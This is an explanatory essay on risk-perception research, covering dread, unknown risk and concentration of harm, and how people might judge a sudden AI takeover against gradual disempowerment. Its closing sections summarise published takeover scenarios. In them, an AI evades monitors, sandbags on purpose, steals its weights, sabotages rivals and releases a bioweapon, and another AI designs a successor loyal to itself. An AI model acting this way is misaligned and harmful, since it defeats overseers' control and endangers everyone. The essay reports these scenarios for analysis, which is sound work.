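# Dread, suddenness and the perceived severity of sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

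## What are dread and unknown risk, and how are they measured?

People do not fear hazards in proportion to the deaths those hazards cause, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied what else shapes their judgement. The main method is the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for a small number of factors behind the ratings. They repeatedly find two, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk covers hazards that provoke gut-level dread, can kill many people at once, usually kill whoever they strike and feel uncontrollable. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by scientists or the people at risk.

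The best-known example is a disagreement over nuclear power. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports how four groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first. Professional risk assessors ranked it 20th, one place below railroads. The assessors ranked motor vehicles first, followed by smoking and alcohol, and they placed X-rays seventh, while the League members placed them 22nd. The same comparison appears in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in *Science* that became the standard statement of the paradigm.

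Ignorance of death tolls can't fully explain why lay people and expert assessors rated risks differently. *Rating the Risks* (1979) compared both groups' ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which were available for 25 of the 30 hazards. The assessors' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the assessors seem to have equated risk with annual fatalities. Lay ratings followed the estimates only loosely, even though lay people could estimate annual deaths tolerably well when asked. For nuclear power, their ratings also reflected expectations of disaster. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two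 million chance of happening in the following year.

The judgments in the expert column also deserve some suspicion. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, objected that the "experts" were a very small group of general risk assessors who claimed to know about very different hazards. By his account, specialists respond differently. Nuclear engineers rated nuclear power as much safer than the public did, but rated radon, a natural source of radiation, about the same.

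An abrupt AI takeover would resemble the reactor accident, since AI systems would quickly seize decisive control and everyone would feel the loss at once. In gradual disempowerment, people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaced them, without any such event.

### Probability, severity, worry and priority

Whether people judge sudden AI catastrophes to be worse than gradual ones depends on which judgement a researcher asks for. Perceived probability is how likely people think an outcome is, and perceived severity is how bad they think it would be. Worry is a feeling, and a person can worry very little about an outcome she rates as both likely and terrible. Priority for action is how much effort or money people want society to put into prevention. Answers to a question like "How risky is this?" reflect some mixture of these, which probably varies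 between respondents.

Slovic and colleagues described an early attempt to separate the harm an accident causes from what it reveals about future danger. They gave 21 women ten hypothetical accidents and asked how much suffering each one caused, how worried and upset the news would leave them, how many people the media should alert, and how much money and effort should go into preventing a repeat. The women also rated how much each accident revealed about the danger of the activity. Ratings of suffering rose with the death toll, but the other ratings followed how much the accident revealed. For example, a partial reactor meltdown that kills one person is alarming evidence about the danger of reactors, while a meteorite that kills 4,000 people in a stadium reveals little about the danger of meteorites. With so few raters and accidents, the result is only suggestive. The more revealing accidents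 were also mostly the less deadly ones, so the design can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. Still, the women clearly treated how bad an accident was and how much should be done about it as different questions.

People may also rate a risk as high without wanting it reduced. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978), the founding study of the paradigm, asked people how much safer each hazard would have to become before its risk was acceptable. People wanted the largest reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the exercise with data from 2013 and found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, neither of them statistically significant. Participants rated handguns as the riskiest item on the list but, on average, called the present level of risk about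 right. They wanted motor vehicles, which they thought less risky, to be several times safer. Perhaps they had given up on making handguns safer, or perhaps they thought that the people who take that risk choose it.

Sjöberg concluded from his own surveys that the severity of the consequences matters most, and that probability adds little once it passes a quite low threshold. He also cites Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg's finding that people who define risk by its consequences give higher risk ratings than people who define it by probability. This complicates comparisons of AI scenarios, because two respondents could agree on how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be, and still give it different risk ratings.

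### From nine scales to two factors

Fischhoff and colleagues chose 30 varied hazards, from vaccinations, bicycles and food colouring to surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged each item's benefits to society, and others judged its risk, defined in the instructions as the risk of dying from the activity. These participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales.

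Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the scales and their wording close to the originals. The last two columns below show their 2013 participants' average ratings of nuclear power and smoking.

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 1.66 |
| Immediacy of death or injury | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 5.54 |
| Known to the people exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 1.79 |
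| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 1.86 |
| Control through skill or diligence | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 5.03 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 5.84 |
| Chronic or catastrophic | kills people one at a time | kills large numbers at once | 5.97 | 2.36 |
| Common or dread | people can think about it calmly | people dread it at gut level | 5.28 | 2.69 |
| Severity of consequences | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 5.08 |

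Smoking comes out nearly as lethal as nuclear power once the harm arrives, and people can still think about it fairly calmly.

On the "severity of consequences" scale, people rate only how likely a mishap or illness is to be fatal, which is much narrower than perceived severity. Someone who thought gradual disempowerment was the worst thing that could happen to humanity might give it a 2 on this scale, because it need not kill anyone. The problem with the chronic–catastrophic scale is that it combines how many people a hazard kills with whether it kills them at the same time.

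The researchers then take the mean of participants' ratings for each hazard on each scale, which gives a table with 30 rows for the hazards and nine columns for the scales. The rest of the analysis uses only these means, so it doesn't capture differences between participants.

The researchers then correlate the columns. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scales rise and fall together across the 30 hazards. In the 2013 data, hazards that science understood poorly also tended to be poorly understood by the people exposed (0.85), dreaded hazards tended to be lethal (0.75), and involuntary hazards tended to be uncontrollable (−0.80, negative because a high score on the control scale means more control). The nine scales overlap so much that they measure fewer than nine distinct qualities.

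Factor analysis compresses the overlap. In the version that these studies use, principal components, the computer looks for the weighted combination of the nine scales that captures as much as possible of the variation among hazards. It then looks for a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. Each scale has a loading on each factor, which is simply its correlation with that factor. To find a factor's share of the total variance, square its nine loadings, add them up and divide by nine:

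share of variance = (sum of the squared loadings) ÷ 9

In 2013 the squared loadings on the first factor add up to 4.23, or 47 per cent of the variance, and those on the second add up to 3.31, or 37 per cent. The first factor is unknown risk, because newness, delay and the two knowledge scales loaded most strongly on it. The second is dread risk, because its strongest loadings came from the dread scale (0.90), uncontrollability (0.88) and catastrophic potential (0.85).

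Factor analysis calculates the loadings, and researchers name the factors. They also partly choose where the two axes lie, since rotating them together doesn't change how much variance they jointly explain. In the 1978 results, the first factor explained 59 per cent of the variance and the second 21. The dread scale loaded on both, while controllability loaded almost entirely on the first. Fox-Glassman and Weber found a more even split in their own data and read it as a sign that dread had gained influence since the 1970s, though they warned that both samples were too small for a proper comparison. But rotating the 1978 axes by about 40 degrees changes the shares to roughly 42 and 37 per cent, with loadings on the second factor of 0.89 for dread, 0.82 for catastrophic potential and 0.72 for uncontrollability. These figures are close to those from 2013. Most of the apparent change in public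 feeling is therefore probably due to how the axes were rotated, which is good news for the paradigm because it would mean the underlying pattern barely changed in 35 years.

Dread risk and unknown risk together account for 84 per cent of the variance in the nine scales and 60 per cent of the variance in perceived risk. In the 2013 data, hazards higher on dread risk got higher risk ratings, while hazards higher on unknown risk got lower ones, by about the same amount. This is presumably because of which hazards were on the list, since familiar killers such as handguns and smoking rank near the top and food colouring ranks near the bottom. We therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar technology causes extra alarm just because it is unfamiliar.

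### The map of 81 hazards

Slovic's group went on to a larger survey, with 90 hazards and 18 characteristics, and *Perception of risk* made its results famous as a map of 81 hazards with dread risk along one axis and unknown risk along the other. The longer list of characteristics fills out both factors:

- Dread risk: uncontrollable, dreaded, globally catastrophic, fatal, unfair in who bears the risk and who gets the benefit, dangerous to future generations, hard to reduce, increasing, involuntary.
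- Unknown risk: unobservable, new, delayed in its effects, unknown to the people exposed, unknown to science.

Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both dread and unknown risk. Nerve gas, large dams and commercial aviation are dreaded but familiar. Microwave ovens and water chlorination are unfamiliar but not dreaded, and bicycles and power mowers score low on both factors.

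The dread factor is much broader than the dread scale. It is a composite of ratings, and several of them (fatality, global catastrophe, harm to future generations) are good reasons to think a hazard serious. A high score on dread risk is therefore not evidence that emotion has replaced judgement, although commentators often use the term that way. Not all of the ratings favour sudden events. A slow loss of human control could score very high on "hard to reduce" and "dangerous to future generations". Delay is part of the unknown risk factor.

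Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Experts' risk ratings were much less closely related to a hazard's position on the map. The researchers also studied signal potential, which is how far an accident serves as a warning about worse to come. When 78 students rated the signal potential of accidents with one or two deaths, their ratings correlated 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.58 with dread risk. A combination of the two correlated 0.92 with the ratings.

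### How the result has held up

For their small replication, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and kept 75 after attention checks. Only 33 of those gave the overall risk ratings. The ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk still correlated 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, but individual hazards had moved. Nuclear power, once an outlier on both factors, had dropped to tenth place on unknown risk but was still extreme on dread, which suggests that a hazard can become familiar without becoming less dreaded.

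A list of hazards such as alcoholic beverages and bicycles is little help in understanding how people see newer and vaguer threats. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) updated the list, asking 382 people online about 24 activities and technologies, nine of them new, including global warming and fake news on the internet. The same two factors, dread and unknown risk, appeared in the averaged responses. This is encouraging for using the method to study slow AI harms, because global warming and fake news are very diffuse hazards. The data for individuals, however, gave only modest support for the two factors. People who saw large benefits in an activity also saw little risk in it. This relationship was very strong, but earlier studies could easily miss it because different people had rated risks and benefits.

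The largest data set gives less support for two independent dimensions. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on the same nine dimensions, and called the data set the Basel Risk Norms. Two components again explained most of the variance, almost 80 per cent, but the first accounted for nearly all of that, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component combined dread and fatality with much of what the paradigm assigns to unknown risk, and it correlated 0.82 with overall riskiness. The dread component therefore survives a thirtyfold increase in the number of hazards, but the independent second component largely does not. The nine ratings still predicted average perceived risk well, explaining 82 per cent of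 its variance across risks that the researchers had held back when fitting the model.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied the nine measures to the American public's views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality grouped together in all four cases, as did the two knowledge questions. Lack of control and involuntary exposure were less consistent, forming a third factor of their own in two of the four. The published loadings of control and voluntariness on the dread factor also changed more than those of the other scales between 1978 and 2013, though the choice of axes could account for much of that change. Loss of control is central to stories about an AI takeover, but it would be risky to infer from the map alone that it is what frightens people.

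### Sjöberg's objections

The most damaging criticism of the model concerns its reliance on average ratings. *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) estimates that the model explains around 20 per cent of the variance in raw data, whereas researchers had reported 60 per cent or more using means. Averaging reduces the variation that people do not share. Suppose that one quarter of the variance in individual ratings comes from shared perceptions of how hazards differ, and the rest from personal opinion and noise. Averaging the ratings of 75 people divides the variance from opinion and noise by 75, so the shared part makes up 96 per cent of what is left. A model that captures the shared part will therefore fit the averages very well, even though it explains little of any one person's ratings.

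Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the ratings of 95 lay people to see whether, for each hazard separately, the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. Across hazards, average dread and average perceived risk correlated 0.68. Across people within a single hazard, the correlation averaged 0.19, and for nuclear power it was 0.24. They called the within-hazard results "modest support", and pointed out that careless answers and personal habits in using rating scales lower such correlations. Also, if everyone in the sample dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some of them rate it riskier than others do.

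That reanalysis both stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) separated the effects of these two changes in a study in Santiago, Chile, and found that each reduced the fit by a similar amount. Some of the sharp drop in fit that Sjöberg's side attributes to averaging therefore comes from comparing people instead of hazards. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) likewise reports that the paradigm has more explanatory power for individual participants than researchers had thought.

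Averages are a reasonable way to test whether a population judges an abrupt AI takeover worse than gradual disempowerment, because that is a comparison between hazards. But dread and unknown risk explain little about why one voter is frightened of AI and her neighbour isn't, and quoting the impressive figures as if they applied to individuals would be misleading.

Sjöberg also argued that the list of scales had left out at least one major factor, the sense that a technology tampers with nature, and that in some data sets this factor accounts for the effect of dread. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he added that novelty matters little and that researchers had never measured dread properly. The last point has some merit. The standard item contrasts dread with risks that people "have learned to live with", so a low score could mean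 that people feel calm or just that they are used to the hazard.

Sjöberg's deepest objection is that people probably dread a hazard because they have already concluded it is dangerous, whereas the paradigm usually holds that dread makes the hazard seem risky. Dread and perceived risk would be correlated in either case, so the correlation can't show which causes the other.

In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed the average ratings from the 90-hazard survey, leaving out items such as terrorism and warfare, to find what predicted dread and perceived risk. Expected annual deaths predicted perceived risk quite strongly (standardised coefficient 0.37) but hardly predicted dread (0.05). If dread simply reflected perceived risk, the same things should have predicted both, so this is some evidence that it doesn't. The gap is smaller than the paper's conclusion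 suggests, because deaths did predict dread when Gregory and Mendelsohn recoded the rating scales more coarsely (0.23, against 0.62 for perceived risk). Different predictors also don't show whether dread or perceived risk comes first.

In the 1980s, Slovic and colleagues proposed an experiment that could settle which characteristics of a hazard change people's judgements. It would use artificial hazard profiles in which catastrophic potential, scientific uncertainty, dread and other characteristics vary independently. The same design would work for onset speed if researchers described AI catastrophes that had the same death toll, probability and final outcome, and differed only in how fast they arrived.

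## Is suddenness part of dread?

The original ratings give little support to the idea that people dread disasters partly because disasters are sudden. People dreaded hazards that kill immediately only slightly more than hazards that kill after a delay, and the scale for immediate versus delayed harm belongs mainly to unknown risk. Dread does go with killing many people at once, which is a different property from killing immediately.

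### The scale for delayed harm

In the data that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013, ratings of how delayed the harm is had a loading on (that is, correlation with) dread risk of only −0.18, and a loading on unknown risk of 0.83. Squaring these loadings shows that dread risk accounts for 3 per cent of the variance in the delay ratings, and unknown risk for 69 per cent. High ratings mean delayed harm, so the loading on dread risk would be strongly negative if suddenness were a large part of dread.

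The 1978 results seem to support the common assumption a bit more. Fischhoff and colleagues found loadings of 0.70 on unknown risk and −0.45 on dread risk, or 49 and 20 per cent of the variance. But fatality, with a loading of 0.91, dominated their second factor, which they called "Severity". The rotation that makes the 1978 results resemble those from 2013 also removes the apparent link between dread and immediate harm.

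| Loading of the delay scale | Unknown risk | Dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, axes as published | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| 1978, axes rotated by 40 degrees | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 2013 | 0.83 | −0.18 |

Correlations between individual scales don't depend on the choice of axes. In 2013, delay correlated −0.28 with dread, −0.34 with catastrophic potential and −0.62 with fatality. With 30 hazards, only the correlation with fatality is statistically significant, so the other two could be due to chance.

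Even the weak link with dread probably exists because the fast hazards on the list were also the deadly ones. Dread and fatality correlated 0.75, so anything that goes with fatality will tend to go with dread too. The published correlations are enough to calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely delay and dread would be related among hazards with the same fatality rating:

(−0.28 − (−0.62 × 0.75)) ÷ √((1 − 0.62²) × (1 − 0.75²)) ≈ 0.36

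The sign has reversed, which suggests that among equally deadly hazards, people dreaded the delayed ones slightly more. A figure of 0.36 from 30 hazards is also compatible with no relationship, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people dread hazards because they kill quickly.

Delay was also only weakly correlated with overall perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.09 across hazards, compared with 0.68 for dread. Among people rating the same hazard, the correlation with delay averaged 0.04.

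The choice of hazards is an important weakness in these results. In 2013 the items with the most delayed harm were X-rays, food colouring, smoking, food preservatives and contraceptives, and of these, participants thought only smoking was likely to be fatal. The items with the most immediate harm included handguns, mountain climbing and motorcycles. Almost nothing on the list is slow, deadly and imposed on people against their will, so the results are weak evidence of how people would see a slow catastrophe.

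### Four meanings of "sudden"

Some of the confusion comes from the word itself, which can refer to at least four properties of a harm:

- Onset speed is how fast harm grows from its first appearance to its full extent. A flash flood can peak within hours, while a drought may worsen for years.
- Latency is the delay between exposure to a hazard and the harm it causes. Someone who breathes in asbestos may fall ill decades later.
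- Concentration is how far a given total of harm falls in one event instead of many small ones. A plane crash that kills 300 people is more concentrated than 300 fatal car crashes.
- Surprise is how unexpected the harm is. People can be surprised by a slow harm, for example when they learn that their water has been poisoning them for years.

Official definitions sometimes merge speed and surprise. *The Sendai Framework Terminology* (2017), a glossary from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines a sudden-onset disaster as one triggered by an event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly". A hurricane that forecasters have tracked for a week would count because it arrives quickly, even though it surprises few people. The glossary's examples of slow-onset disasters include drought, sea-level rise and epidemic disease, although the first sign of a new epidemic can be a great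 surprise.

Latency also makes it harder to say when harm happens. Heinzerling (2001), writing about environmental law, points out that pollution limits start to reduce people's risk of illness and death as soon as they take effect, but may not reduce the number of deaths for many years. A hazard with a long latency can therefore be urgent before anyone dies from it, because people are already at risk.

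None of the nine scales measures onset speed, and neither does the longer list of 18 characteristics. The classic delay scale measures latency, and the chronic–catastrophic scale measures concentration, though imperfectly. The longer list includes whether a risk is increasing, but a risk can increase slowly and still end in a very fast disaster. The scales for newness and scientific knowledge come closest to measuring surprise, but they concern how well people understand a hazard in general, and a well-understood hazard such as an earthquake can still strike without warning.

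Suddenness probably seems so closely tied to dread because of concentration, meaning many deaths at once. The chronic–catastrophic scale, which measures this, is a major part of the dread factor, and in 2013 it correlated 0.68 with the dread scale. But participants gave railroads 5.08 out of 7 for killing many people at once and only 2.47 for dread. They gave surgery 2.28 for killing many at once and 4.58 for dread, second only to nuclear power on the list. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over what happens to her, and this may matter more than how many people die at once.

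The wording of the chronic–catastrophic scale makes it hard to apply to AI scenarios. The instructions described the chronic end as a continual risk. Gradual disempowerment would be continual and would affect nearly everyone, so a careful participant could defend an answer at either end. Some participants may have had the same problem with motor vehicles, which scored 4.10, well above the average of 3.19. Most fatal crashes kill one or two people, so these participants may have been thinking of total deaths each year.

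### Cancer, car crashes and reactor accidents

Three familiar hazards show how far the meanings of "sudden" can come apart.

| | Onset speed | Latency | Concentration | Surprise | Dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer from pollution | slow | years or decades | low | high for the patient, low for society | high |
| Car crashes | seconds | almost none | low | high for the driver, low for society | low |
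| Reactor accidents | minutes to days | from none to decades | high | high | high |

Cancer is slow in nearly every sense, but people still dread it. Radioactive waste, which people fear largely because it can cause cancer, is at the high-dread end of Slovic and colleagues' map. But smoking also causes cancer after a long delay, and in 2013 its dread score was slightly below average. Since the latency is similar, something else must explain the difference. Control and choice are good candidates, because participants rated smoking as controllable and voluntary, and few people would say that about living near a leaking waste site.

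Car crashes are a strong counterexample to the idea that speed produces dread. A crash takes seconds and usually catches the people in the car completely by surprise. Participants rated the harm from motor vehicles as immediate (2.23) but gave them just 2.56 for dread. Across a whole country, the deaths occur at a steady, predictable rate, and people have had a century to get used to them.

Reactor accidents are harder to classify as sudden or gradual. The accident may take only hours, but radiation can cause fatal cancers for decades. Participants' ratings reflected both, putting nuclear power on the delayed side of the latency scale and near the top of the chronic–catastrophic scale. Lay people in the 1970s gave similar answers. *Rating the Risks* describes them as seeing nuclear power as delayed, catastrophic and dreaded, so delay clearly didn't prevent dread in this case.

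An accident can also cause great alarm without causing much immediate or delayed harm. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately, and Slovic and colleagues wrote that experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. They wrote that it still led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. In their view, people took the accident as a sign that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. If so, people could in principle learn the same thing from evidence that accumulates slowly, although a single dramatic accident is much easier to notice.

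### Do delayed and poorly understood harms seem less risky?

If delay belongs to unknown risk, we also need to know how unknown risk affects people's judgements. In 2013, each extra point on the unknown risk factor was associated with a risk rating about 4.5 points lower. Average ratings on the list ranged from 17 to 77.

Taken at face value, this predicts that people will see relatively little risk in harms that arrive late and are hard to observe. Epistemic erosion, a slow decline in a society's ability to form true beliefs and tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, fits that description well. An abrupt AI takeover might also score high on unknown risk, since nobody has seen one, but it would score very high on dread too.

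I wouldn't put much weight on this prediction, and neither should anyone designing policy around it.

The unknown risk factor combines several ratings that seem to have opposite effects on perceived risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales into one regression, delay made no significant difference. A hazard one point newer had a risk rating 14.4 points higher, while a hazard one point less familiar to the people exposed had a rating 17.3 points lower. AI is both new and poorly understood, so these effects would largely cancel out. The individual coefficients are unreliable, because nine overlapping scales are too many for 30 hazards. In the same regression, hazards that people could control more easily seemed much riskier, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

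The narrow range of hazards is an even bigger problem. The newest item on the list was nuclear power, and even that scored near the middle of the newness scale. Participants placed all 30 hazards on the "known" half of the scale for scientific knowledge, and the least understood was food colouring, at 3.23. The list therefore included nothing that participants considered really new or mysterious, and applying the results to advanced AI means extrapolating far beyond what they rated. The much longer list from Hussain and colleagues does include AI, but they finished collecting ratings in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's launch.

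More recent evidence suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't make AI seem riskier. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, on seven digital hazards. Generative AI scored highest on unknown risk, with 4.50 out of 7 against 3.56 for the next hazard, sharing information on social media. Yet its perceived risk was 3.94, far below theft of online credentials (6.34) and above only ordinary internet browsing. Workers' ratings of generative AI's risk correlated with how much they dreaded it (0.47) but not with how unknown they found it (−0.05).

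The survey defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT as an example. Respondents were presumably thinking about everyday tools rather than about losing control of civilisation. Carbone and colleagues also averaged delay with the other unknown-risk items, so their results can't isolate the effect of delay.

### An experiment with large and small disasters

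Ratings can't show whether people act differently when harm is concentrated. Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) examined this in *The day after the disaster* with a computer game they call a microworld. They pooled seven experiments with 841 undergraduates in Australia and Britain. In each of 400 rounds, a participant chose a house in one of three villages and earned points for living there. One village was safe. The other two gave more points in a normal round, but a disaster could strike them, and anyone whose house it hit lost several hundred points.

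In one risky village, disasters came once in 100 rounds on average and hit 90 per cent of the houses. In the other, they came once in 10 rounds and hit 9 per cent. The risk to any one house was the same:

0.01 × 0.90 = 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.009 per round

The damage to a house was the same too, and an on-screen panel showed all these figures throughout the game. The other houses were only squares on a map, so participants lost no more in a large disaster than in a small one.

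People still reacted more strongly to the large disasters. Of the 404 participants whose first disaster was large, 52 per cent left the village in the next round, compared with 28 per cent of the 277 whose first disaster was small. Among those who stayed, response times rose by about 10 seconds after a large disaster, compared with 6 seconds after a small one.

The difference in how often participants left the village partly reflects the design of the game. After a small disaster, 91 per cent of the village's houses were still undamaged, so participants could move to one of those without leaving. After a large one, they had to go to another village to find many undamaged houses. If we also count moves within the village, the rates are about 74 per cent after a large disaster and 63 per cent after a small one. Concentration still seems to matter, but less than the difference in leaving suggests.

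The reaction also didn't become a lasting preference. When the risky villages paid about as well as the safe one over the long run, participants chose the village with large disasters in 30 per cent of rounds and the village with small disasters in 29 per cent. When disasters did more damage, making the safe village the better choice, the figures were 23 and 25 per cent. Many participants who fled to the safe village later went back, and 261 of them experienced at least three disasters.

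Surprise alone doesn't seem to explain the reaction. Some participants could see disasters strike villages where they weren't living, but even large ones didn't make them more likely to move. Disasters that hit neighbouring houses had a small effect, and those that hit the participant's own house had a much bigger one. Surprise could still contribute, because an unexpected loss of one's own may feel very different from an unexpected loss somewhere else. Participants in the village with small disasters also saw their neighbours' houses hit about every ten rounds, which may have prepared them for their own house being hit.

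The experiment varied how concentrated the harm was but not how fast it arrived, since every disaster did all its damage within a single round. So it can't show whether people would tolerate a disaster that spread slowly from house to house. The students were also playing for only about $2.50. For an abrupt AI takeover, the overall choices between villages are probably more informative than the moves made right after a disaster, because people would have to judge the risk beforehand and might get no chance to react. Liang and colleagues found almost no difference between concentrated and scattered harm in those overall choices.

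## What would sudden and gradual AI catastrophes look like?

In the best-known stories of an abrupt AI takeover, the AI spends months or years preparing before most people see any harm, while one of the main stories of slow decline ends in a rapid collapse. We therefore need to know what happens in each catastrophe, and in what order, to work out how people would judge it. Nobody has observed any of these catastrophes, and the accounts below come from people who consider them serious possibilities.

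### Abrupt takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and training rewards behaviour without directly setting motives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich sugar, but humans then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They think a superhuman AI would develop similarly unexpected goals, and that people would be in the way of most of them. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect even an AI with the abilities of a "moderately genius human" to win a conflict, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people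 and work around the clock.

Their book illustrates this with a fictional model called Sable, whose story is retold in detail in SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable's developer runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve hard mathematics problems. During the run, its reasoning changes into a form that the company's monitoring systems can't interpret. The company will train later versions on the reasoning that solved the problems, so Sable repeats certain thoughts as it works, and the training builds them into every later copy. Sable also chooses not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when the book came out, to avoid attracting attention.

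Days later the company releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies of Sable start coordinating, steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and get hold of computing power that nobody monitors. Over roughly five months they earn money, befriend isolated people, look for ways into biology laboratories and sabotage rival AI developers.

Then a virus that Sable designed escapes from a laboratory. It feels like a mild cold, but about a month later it causes 12 types of cancer. Within six months a tenth of humanity has died, which would be about 800 million people today. The survivors need Sable's help to design cures, and they fill the gaps in the workforce with AI and robots. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to make itself more intelligent and rapidly becomes a superintelligence. It then either kills the remaining humans deliberately or lets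 them die as its industry overheats the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer this as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that any particular path is unlikely but that many lead to the same outcome. They also deliberately chose a slow version. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say Sable could plausibly have gone straight from the overnight test to superintelligence, but that readers would have found a faster story less believable.

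Reviewers have doubted that speed. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the weakest part of the book's case is the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* complains that the book hardly defends fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human level to above it on most intellectual tasks. I think that's a fair criticism of the ending, but the pandemic, which would be the worst disaster in human history, happens before Sable becomes superintelligent and so doesn't depend on the jump.

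AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, has a much longer gap between the loss of control and the first deaths. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is racing a Chinese rival. In the "race" ending, events go like this:

- October 2027: A whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it.
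- November 2027: Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following the company's rules.
- December 2027: Agent-5 advises senior politicians and military leaders, and the economy is booming. This is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future.
- 2028: OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs but the government compensates them generously. By the end of the year, AI-run factories are making a million robots a month.
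- 2029: The American and Chinese AIs agree to a joint successor, which both countries celebrate as a peace deal. Most diseases have cures and poverty has ended.
- Mid-2030: The joint AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours.

Humans lose control about two and a half years before anyone dies from the takeover, and for most people those years are the best of their lives. They trust the AI more with every month that passes without a disaster, and people who had warned about AI are mocked.

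The order of events in *AI 2027* matters more than the dates. The co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach human level in all areas, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. The scenario also has a "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain returns to a model whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with power over its future. A follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), replaces the single dominant company with three that are only a month apart at the start of 2027.

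### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose control without any AI plotting against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can function without human work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, and that we overlook it because nobody has lived without it.

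People earn money mainly by working, and their spending determines much of what companies produce. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of US GDP has been about 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work more cheaply, a company that insists on human staff and oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. Companies can also copy an AI system as often as they like, without paying it a minimum wage or social security contributions. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which makes AI more likely to take it over. As wages shrink, people lose influence as customers, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Meanwhile, AI systems make more of the decisions about investment and suppliers.

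Culture has also depended on people, because stories, customs and ideologies could spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on most cultural material would remove that limit. They would also produce more addictive entertainment and more persuasive conspiracy theories faster than people could learn to resist them. People would have good reasons to take part, because an AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most humans can.

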